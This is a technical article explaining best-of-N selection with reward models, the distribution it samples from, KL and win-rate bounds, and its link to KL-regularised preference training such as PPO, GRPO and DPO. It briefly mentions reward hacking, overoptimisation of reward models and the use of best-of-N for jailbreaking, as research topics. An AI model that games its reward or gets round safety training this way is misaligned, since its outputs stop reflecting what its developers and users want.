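# Best-of-N selection with a reward model, and how it relates to preference training

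## How best-of-N selection and preference training work

Best-of-N selection and preference training are two ways to get better answers from a language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Preference training uses such scores, or the human judgements behind them, to change the language model so that a single answer tends to be good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, is a form of preference training.

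### Language models and reward models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one of them. Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For a given prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over all possible answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define it this way and also call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The same question can produce a good answer on one draw and a poor one on the next, and best-of-N selection depends on this variation. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature zero, the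 sampler always takes the most likely token, so every draw gives the same answer and selection has no effect.

The base policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, generates the candidate answers and is also the starting model for preference training. It is usually a pretrained model that its developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

Scoring answers takes a second ingredient. Asking people to grade answers on an absolute scale is awkward, so developers usually show them two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality $r^*$, the true reward, and that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the gap between the two:

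$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have the same reward score, each is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time when the gap is one point, and about 95% of the time when it is three points.

Nobody observes $r^*$. The reward model, $\hat r$, is a learned estimate of it: typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts its weights to minimise

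$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the human preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Since only the difference enters, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing, a point that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state formally. A score of 2.3 therefore means little by itself; it has to stand beside the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

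The data are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers who compared the same two summaries agreed 72% of the time. Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists at all when the only evidence for it is a set of pairwise choices. Most work on both methods assumes that one does, because this makes the mathematics tractable.

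### Best-of-N selection

Given a prompt $x$, a base policy and a reward model, the algorithm has three steps, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) sets out in the same form:

1. Draw $N$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Compute the score $\hat r(x, y_i)$ of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees only the one that scored 0.7. With $N = 1$, this is ordinary sampling. As $N$ grows, the average score of the returned answer never falls, because adding candidates can't lower the maximum. Whether the true reward also rises depends on how good the reward model is.

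Best-of-N selection goes by several names. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, list "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserves "rejection sampling" for a training method in which developers fine-tune a model on its own top-scoring answers, whereas plain best-of-N does not train the language model.

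### Preference training

Preference training looks for a policy $\pi$ whose answers score well without straying too far from the base policy. In its standard form it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto answers that the base policy rarely gives. Suppose that the base policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the new policy gives it every time. The divergence is then $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

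The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many reward points the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their final summarisation models. At that value, a shift of 4.6 nats subtracts about 0.23 points, so it improves the objective only if it raises the expected score by more than that. They give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

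The objective has an exact mathematical solution, but computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so practical methods approach it in different ways.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic choice for RLHF, trains the policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the score, token by token, then updates the policy to make the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse-than-expected answers less likely. The expected reward comes from another network, the value function, which is trained alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come at each point in an answer. PPO also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, so that a lucky batch cannot change the policy too much. The method is computationally demanding, in part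 because the extra networks can be large. In the summarisation work, the value function and the reward model were each the same size as the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the value function. For each prompt it draws a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and judges each one against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

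The four scores from the earlier example, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, become roughly +1.4, −0.7, +0.4 and −1.2. An update raises the probability of the answers with positive values and lowers that of the others. It uses a similar limit on step size to PPO's, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. Like best-of-N, GRPO draws several answers and scores them, but it learns from all four instead of keeping only the top one. Some recent versions depart from the objective above. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the KL term and takes its rewards from a rule-based checker, so the rewards no longer depend on human preference.

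Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov and colleagues used the link between a reward function and its optimal policy to write the reward in terms of the policy itself, as $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves a loss on the compared pairs:

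$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the policy in place of the reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO and GRPO learn from answers the policy generates during training. According to Lambert, DPO comes out "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but developers of leading models still use it widely because it is simple and quick to iterate on.

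### Searching at each prompt or storing the result in the weights

Best-of-N searches for a good response by generating N candidates, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the best. The result applies only to that prompt. The model's weights don't change, so each new prompt takes as much computation as the first. Preference training does its computation in advance and stores the result in the weights, so each answer afterward takes only one sample.

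A rough calculation shows when best-of-$N$ uses more computation than reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days, or 28 million GPU-seconds, to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model with reinforcement learning. Suppose, for illustration, that drawing and scoring one answer takes one GPU-second. Best-of-64 then uses about 63 GPU-seconds more per prompt than a single draw from a trained model, so the two methods use equal computation at around 440,000 prompts. A research group with a few thousand test questions would be far below that number, and a popular chat service would pass it quickly. The calculation leaves out training the reward model, which both methods need. The $N$ draws can run in parallel, so the user need not wait $N$ times as long.

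Best-of-N selection needs samples and scores but no access to the weights, and a developer can quickly swap in a different reward model. It scores the candidate answers to each prompt directly, while a trained policy has to generalize from other prompts. However, best-of-N can only return an answer that the base policy generated. Gao and colleagues describe it as searching "very locally around the initial policy". In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so changes can accumulate.

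Selecting among whole answers is one of several ways to use more computation at test time, after training has ended. A finer-grained variant selects block by block: the model drafts several versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, report that this generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many samples. Tree search keeps several partial answers and returns to an earlier branch when a later one scores poorly. Both methods need scores for unfinished text, which is harder to judge than a complete answer. In longer reasoning, the model instead writes one long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Sriraman and Block call this serial scaling and best-of-N parallel scaling. They point out that the reinforcement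 learning that teaches models to reason at length itself depends on drawing many answers in parallel.

### Origins

Best-of-N in its present form goes back to OpenAI's work on summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons to train models to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models on these comparisons, then fine-tuned their summarisers with PPO under a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

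Best-of-N appears mostly in the paper's appendices, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning "requiring no training". The team sampled $N$ summaries at temperature 0.7 and kept the one with the highest score. Labelers compared new summaries selected with $N$ between 8 and 512, and their comparisons were used to train later reward models. The team also used best-of-N, with $N$ up to 2,048, to test whether people still liked the summaries when a scoring rule was optimized heavily. ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, did clearly worse in this test than the learned reward models.

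Selection became central a year later in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web through text commands and drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question. The best system combined a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human demonstrators with best-of-64 selection, and used no reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally exceed 50%, so the result is probably due mostly to selection.

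Nakano and colleagues also tested whether a fixed amount of test-time computation is better used on a larger model or on more samples. The efficient combinations were 4 samples for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for one with 175 billion. Some selection was worthwhile at every size, but drawing many samples from a small model was an inefficient use of computation.

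### Uses in 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence on how deployed products use best-of-N. Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques, but gives no sample counts and does not establish that any particular product runs the plain three-step algorithm. Researchers use best-of-N as a standard baseline for both preference training and more elaborate test-time methods. Beirami and colleagues also cite work that applies it to jailbreaking, where an attacker gets a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent.

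There is much more evidence that developers use best-of-N selection in training. They generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more, score them with a reward model and fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. Meta's Llama 2 chat models are a well-known example. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used methods in preference fine-tuning and also one of the least documented, and notes that it can follow instruction tuning or a round of reinforcement learning. Newer research on best-of-N distillation trains a model so that a single answer from it resembles one chosen by the full selection procedure. This moves the extra computation from every prompt to a single training run.

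## The distribution that best-of-N samples from

Best-of-N selection is equivalent to sampling from a new policy, $\pi^{(N)}$, in which high-scoring answers are more common and low-scoring ones rarer than under the base policy. A short calculation gives its exact probabilities, which determine its mean reward, its win rate against the base policy and its KL divergence from that policy. Researchers also use these three measures to judge preference-trained policies. All three depend on the reward model's scores, not on the true reward.

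### The probability of each answer

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The base policy gives A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. We can arrange the answers along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, giving each a segment as long as its probability. A then covers 0 to 0.5, B covers 0.5 to 0.8 and C covers 0.8 to 1. Picking a uniformly random point on the line and taking the answer there is the same as drawing an answer from the base policy.

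Best-of-N picks $N$ points. Since the line runs from worst to best, the selected answer is the one under the rightmost point. That point lies to the left of a position $u$ only if all $N$ points do, which has probability $u^N$. For example, C is not selected only if all $N$ points land to the left of 0.8, which has probability $0.8^N$.

Beirami and colleagues derive the general formula in this way. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw from the base policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The stretch belonging to $y$ then runs from $F^-(y)$ to $F(y)$, and $y$ wins when the rightmost point falls inside it:

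$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

With four draws, the three answers come out as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Base probability | $F^-$ | $F$ | Probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $0.8^4 - 0.5^4 = 0.3471$ |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.5904$ |

The mean reward rises from 0.70 to 1.53. C becomes about three times as likely, and A's probability falls to an eighth of what it was. B's probability rises to 0.39 at $N=2$, then falls as more batches contain C. If several answers share a score, the formula gives their combined probability, and random tie-breaking divides it in proportion to their base probabilities.

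The same distribution has a second form, which shows more directly how selection reweights the base policy. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write it as a product:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \times F(y)^{N-1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

The factor $F(y)^{N-1}$ penalizes any answer that the base policy can improve on, shrinking exponentially in $N$, and equals 1 for the best answer. The sum corrects for the chance of drawing the same answer more than once, and it lies between 1 and $N$. For C at $N=4$, the product is $0.2 \times 1 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512)$, which again gives 0.5904.

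Both forms depend only on the order of the rewards, not their size. If C scored 100 instead of 2, selection would return it just as often. By contrast, the tilted policy, which is the optimum of preference training with a KL penalty, gives an answer more weight the larger its reward.

When there are very many possible answers and each is very unlikely, the stretches on the line shrink towards single points. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work in this continuous limit, where the correction for repeats is simply $N$ and the new density is $N F(y)^{N-1}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The position $u$ of the winner on the line, which is its quantile among the base policy's answers, then has density $N u^{N-1}$. Any average under best-of-N becomes an integral over quantiles. *Whether or Where?*, a 2026 paper on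 reward hacking, uses this for true quality: if $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of answers at score quantile $u$, then best-of-N achieves

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes, the identity is standard. It implies that with $N=64$, half of all winners come from the highest-scoring 1.1% of the base policy's answers, so the outcome depends on how well the reward model ranks that small group.

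### How far selection moves from the base policy

In the three-answer example, the KL divergence at $N=4$ is a sum of three terms:

$$0.0625 \log\frac{0.0625}{0.5} + 0.3471 \log\frac{0.3471}{0.3} + 0.5904 \log\frac{0.5904}{0.2} = 0.560 \text{ nats}$$

Nobody can carry out this sum for a real language model, because it runs over every possible answer. Researchers have instead relied on a formula that needs only $N$:

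$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Stiennon and colleagues used it in the summarisation work, and so did Gao and colleagues in their study of overoptimisation. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers an intuition for it. Best-of-N does something like keeping only the top $1/N$ of the distribution. A policy that did exactly this would have a KL divergence of $\log N$. Selection is a little less strict, since the best of four draws misses the top quarter 32% of the time, and the term $(N-1)/N$ accounts for the difference. To get the exact expression, take the KL divergence of the winner's quantile from a uniform one:

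$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ when $u$ is the largest of $N$ uniform draws.

For the example the formula gives 0.636 nats, which is more than the true 0.560. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and not, as much of the literature had assumed, an equality. The integral measures how far selection shifts the rightmost point on the line, but a reader sees only the answer under that point. All positions within one answer's stretch produce the same text. Their proof compares the two quantities stretch by stretch, and one can write the result as

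$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \sum_y \pi^{(N)}(y)\, D(y)$$

Given that $y$ won, the rightmost point's position has some distribution over the stretch of $y$, and $D(y)$ is the KL divergence of that distribution from the uniform one. A KL divergence is never negative, so the formula can overstate the true value but never understate it. In the example, A contributes just over half of the excess. Its stretch is the widest, and when A wins, the rightmost of the four points is usually close to the stretch's upper end.

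Mroueh (2024) proves the same bound differently in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. He represents the scores as transformed draws from an exponential distribution, for which the formula holds exactly. He then applies the data processing inequality, by which passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them. This proof also covers different answers with equal scores, which Beirami and colleagues had excluded. The method also bounds other distances, including total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For best-of-4, total variation cannot exceed 0.47. In the example it is 0.44, all of it moving from A to B and C.

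How much the formula overstates depends on how often the base policy repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that the excess is at most

$$2N(N-1) \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^2$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer, so the whole expression is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the $N$ draws. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the excess is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For $N=64$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, this bound is about 0.008 nats. Long answers usually have probabilities far below one in a million. For example, an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$.

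The formula greatly overestimates the KL divergence when the base policy is likely to give the best answer. Beirami and colleagues give the simplest case, a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only if all $N$ draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-N}$. The true KL divergence is $\log 2 - h(2^{-N})$, where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice. This is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of the better answer. The formula gives 3.17 nats at $N=64$ and grows without limit as $N$ increases. In general, if the base policy gives the best answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the true divergence is at most $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

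The KL divergence can also rise in steps. In another of their constructed cases, the best of five answers has a probability of one in ten thousand and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off near 1.4 nats once best-of-$N$ almost always returns the best of the four common answers. It starts to climb again only as $N$ approaches ten thousand and the rare answer begins to appear among the samples.

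Researchers disagree somewhat about whether any of this matters for real language models. Gui and colleagues argue that the divergence almost equals the bound, because there are so many possible texts and each is so improbable. Their argument is convincing for essays and summaries, but less so for "What is the capital of France?", one of the prompts that Beirami and colleagues gave to Gemma 9B, a Google model. The formula was already loose for that prompt at around 20 draws. In this first experiment, the reward was the answer's own probability under the model, so the most repeated answer won. A second experiment, which rewarded short answers, showed similar trends. The failure therefore occurs in real models, though we can't tell from a few hand-picked prompts how common it is.

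Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs only one extra number, the probability $\varepsilon$ that the base policy assigns to the returned answer. It treats this answer as if it were the best possible one and applies the continuous formula to everything below it:

$$\int_0^{1-\varepsilon} N v^{N-1}\log\big(N v^{N-1}\big)\,dv + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}$$

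In the three-answer example, the estimates average 0.61 nats, between the true divergence of 0.560 and the formula's value of 0.636. The average is conjectured never to fall below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests but has not been proved.

The correction favours best-of-N. Papers often plot reward or win rate against KL divergence to show how much a method improves for a given departure from the base policy. Plots that use the formula put best-of-N too far to the right, so its real trade-off is at least as good as it appears there.

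### The win rate against the base policy

Suppose that one answer from best-of-N competes against one ordinary draw from the base policy, with the reward model as judge. This takes $N+1$ draws in all, $N$ for selection and one for the opponent. All of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The opponent holds it once in $N+1$ times, which leaves best-of-N with a win rate of

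$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

This win rate is exact if no two draws can tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound otherwise. If a tie counts as half a win, an answer's chance of beating a random draw is the midpoint of its interval on the line, $(F(y) + F^-(y))/2$. For A, B and C these midpoints are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9. Weighting them by the best-of-4 probabilities gives a win rate of 0.773, compared with the bound of 0.8.

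As $N$ grows, the win rate approaches $1 - \varepsilon/2$ rather than 1. When $N$ is very large, selection almost always returns the best answer, but the base policy also produces that answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and then the two tie. The limit is 0.9 in the three-answer example and 0.75 in the two-answer case.

Real reward models produce many ties, partly because software stores their scores at low precision. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) scored 960 answers to each of 100 prompts for each of 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. The average share of distinct scores per prompt ranged from 6% to 40% across the combinations. The researchers also computed the average rank of the best-of-N answer among the 960, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which serves as a win rate. For $N$ of 80 or more, this value was at most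 about 0.001 below $N/(N+1)$. The experiment shows that ties of this kind hardly matter for prompts from ordinary preference datasets. It is a weak test of the formula itself, because without ties the two values would have been equal by arithmetic alone.

The win rate measures how often the selected answer scores higher, not by how much, so a win rate near 1 can come with only a small improvement. Even when all the base policy's answers to a prompt are nearly equally good, best-of-64 wins about 98% of the comparisons.

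### Why returns diminish

Picking the better of two answers that each came from best-of-N is the same as running best-of-$2N$. Sessa and colleagues state the general rule that applying best-of-N to the output of best-of-N gives best-of-$N^2$. Each doubling of $N$ adds one more round of pairwise comparison and requires as many new draws as all the earlier rounds together. For example, best-of-64 takes six rounds, and a seventh requires another 64 draws.

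How much a round adds to the score depends on how the scores are spread. If they follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a draw lies more than $t$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. The best of $N$ draws should be near the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds, and setting $e^{-t^2/2} = 1/N$ gives $t = \sqrt{2\log N}$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states the precise version of this classical result: the expected maximum is never more than $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, and the gap shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The gap shrinks slowly, and at $N=256$ the expression still gives 3.33 when the true value is 2.83.

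The table sets the general quantities beside the three-answer example. The Gaussian column gives the expected best score in standard deviations above the mean.

| $N$ | KL bound (nats) | Win-rate bound | Best of $N$ Gaussian scores | Example: mean reward | Example: win rate | Example: true KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.640 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 0.773 | 0.560 |
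| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 0.893 | 1.470 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 0.900 | 1.609 |
| 256 | 4.549 | 0.996 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.900 | 1.609 |

With Gaussian scores, going from 4 to 16 draws adds 0.74 standard deviations to the expected best score with 12 extra answers, while going from 64 to 256 adds about 0.5 with 192 extra answers. In the example, the gains stop altogether because by $N=64$ selection returns C, the best answer available, practically every time. The true KL divergence levels off at $\log 5$, or 1.609 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising.

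Part of this slowdown has nothing to do with best-of-N. Mroueh shows that if the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, then any policy's gain in mean reward over the base policy obeys

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}}$$

The same limit on reward gain applies to a preference-trained policy. A better algorithm cannot raise the limit, because it depends only on the spread of the base policy's scores. In the Gaussian case, best-of-N achieves 91% of the largest possible gain at $N=4$ and 94% at $N=256$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar limit of $R_{\max}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ for scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$. In the three-answer example at $N=4$, this limit is 1.06 and best-of-N gains 0.83.

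Selection would gain more if the scores had heavier tails. If they followed an exponential distribution, each doubling of $N$ would add about 0.69 standard deviations at large $N$. The spread $\sigma$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so taking the best of 64 draws can raise the score a great deal on one question and hardly at all on another.

Best-of-N is peculiar in that its KL divergence from the base policy grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so each additional nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws per prompt. In its summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached that divergence before the true reward began to fall.

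## How best-of-N relates to the optimum of preference training

For each prompt, a single policy maximises the KL-regularised objective of preference training, and it has a simple formula with the reward in an exponent. Best-of-N selection samples from a policy of the same form, but with a different reward. We can therefore compare the two methods mathematically before asking whether a trained model reaches its optimum.

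### The tilted policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\hat r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $\hat r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1. It generally doesn't, so we divide it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, and get a proper policy:

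$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form. The first term, $\beta \log Z$, does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other policy's objective is below the maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. $\pi^*$ is called the tilted policy because it tilts the base policy's probabilities towards answers with high scores.

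In the three-answer example from the previous section, the base policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 0.72$, each extra reward point multiplies an answer's weight by about 4, so the weights become 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2. Dividing by their sum, 4.9, shows that the tilted policy gives A about 10% of the time, B 24% and C 65%. A very large $\beta$ would barely change the base policy's probabilities, and a very small one would put nearly all the probability on C.

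The tilted policy also has the highest mean reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the base policy. A policy with the same divergence and a higher mean reward would have a higher $J$, but the tilted policy already maximizes $J$. Varying $\beta$ therefore traces out the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence. With Gaussian scores, tilting raises the mean reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats. This gain is exactly the upper limit that Mroueh proved for that divergence.

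Search and training can both target this policy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes selection among samples and fine-tuning as two ways of using the same scoring function.

### Best-of-N as the optimum for a different reward

Best-of-N does not tilt by the reward itself. To find out what it does tilt by, take the continuous case, in which no two draws tie, and let $u = F(y)$ be the quantile of an answer among the base policy's answers. The density of best-of-N is then

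$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = N\, u^{N-1}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The power can be rewritten as an exponential:

$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = N\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{(N-1)\log u}$$

This has the form of a tilted policy. Matching $(N-1)\log u$ with $\hat r(y)/\beta$ gives

$$\text{reward} = \log F(y), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

The normalising constant also matches. The quantiles of base-policy answers are uniform between 0 and 1, so $Z = \int_0^1 u^{N-1}\,du = 1/N$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the factor $N$. Best-of-N is therefore an exact optimum of KL-regularised preference training when the reward is the log of an answer's quantile.

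Sessa and colleagues proved the version for discrete answers, where the same answer can come up more than once. The reward then has a second term:

$$r_{\mathrm{BOND}}(y) = \log F(y) + \frac{1}{N-1}\log \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{F^-(y)}{F(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

The correction lies between 0 and $\log N/(N-1)$. For the three answers at $N=4$, the full reward $r$ is −0.693 for A, 0.049 for B and 0.361 for C. With $\beta = 1/3$, multiplying each base probability by $e^{3r}$ gives 0.0625, 0.347 and 0.590, which are the best-of-4 probabilities from the previous section.

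The number of draws thus acts as the KL penalty. With one draw, $\beta$ is infinite and the model's output distribution doesn't change. With two draws $\beta$ is 1, and with 64 it is 1/63. These values are on the scale of log-quantiles, so they aren't comparable to a coefficient such as the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, which is on the scale of the reward model's scores.

The change of scale also affects how the two methods treat different prompts. Quantiles have the same distribution on every prompt, so a given $N$ moves the policy about equally far on each, apart from the effect of repeated answers. Ordinary preference training with a fixed $\beta$ moves the policy further on prompts where the scores are more spread out. Suppose the scores are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another. At $\beta = 1$, the tilted policies have KL divergences of 0.125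 and 2 nats and gain 2.13 reward points on average. Best-of-7 has a KL divergence of about 1.09 nats on each prompt and gains 1.69 points on average. The total KL divergence is nearly the same, but half of best-of-7's total comes from the prompt where there is little to gain. Choosing $N$ separately for each prompt would recover part of the difference.

The log-quantile also explains why best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the scores. If C's reward rose from 2 to 3, the tilted policy at the same $\beta$ would raise C's share from 65% to 88%, while best-of-4 would not change. Best-of-N therefore discards useful information if a three-point lead indicates a much better answer, but it is unaffected if the reward model has exaggerated a small difference.

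The logarithm also makes the reward lopsided. The best possible answer scores only 0.69 more than the median one, while an answer at the first percentile scores 3.9 less. In the example, moving from A to B raises the reward by 0.74 and moving from B to C by only 0.31, although both steps are one point on the original scale. Best-of-N therefore does more to avoid bad answers than to find exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that this asymmetry and the dependence on rank alone make the log-quantile reward more robust to reward hacking than the raw score.

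### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

The win rate against the base policy is simply the average quantile of a policy's answers. An answer at the 80th percentile beats a random draw from the base policy 80% of the time. Maximising the win rate at a given KL divergence is therefore the same problem as before with $u$ as the reward, and Gui and colleagues solve it in this way. The optimum is

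$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{c\,F(y)}$$

where the constant $c$ sets how far the policy moves. Its win rate and KL divergence are

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{c\,(e^c-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{e^c-1} - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}$$

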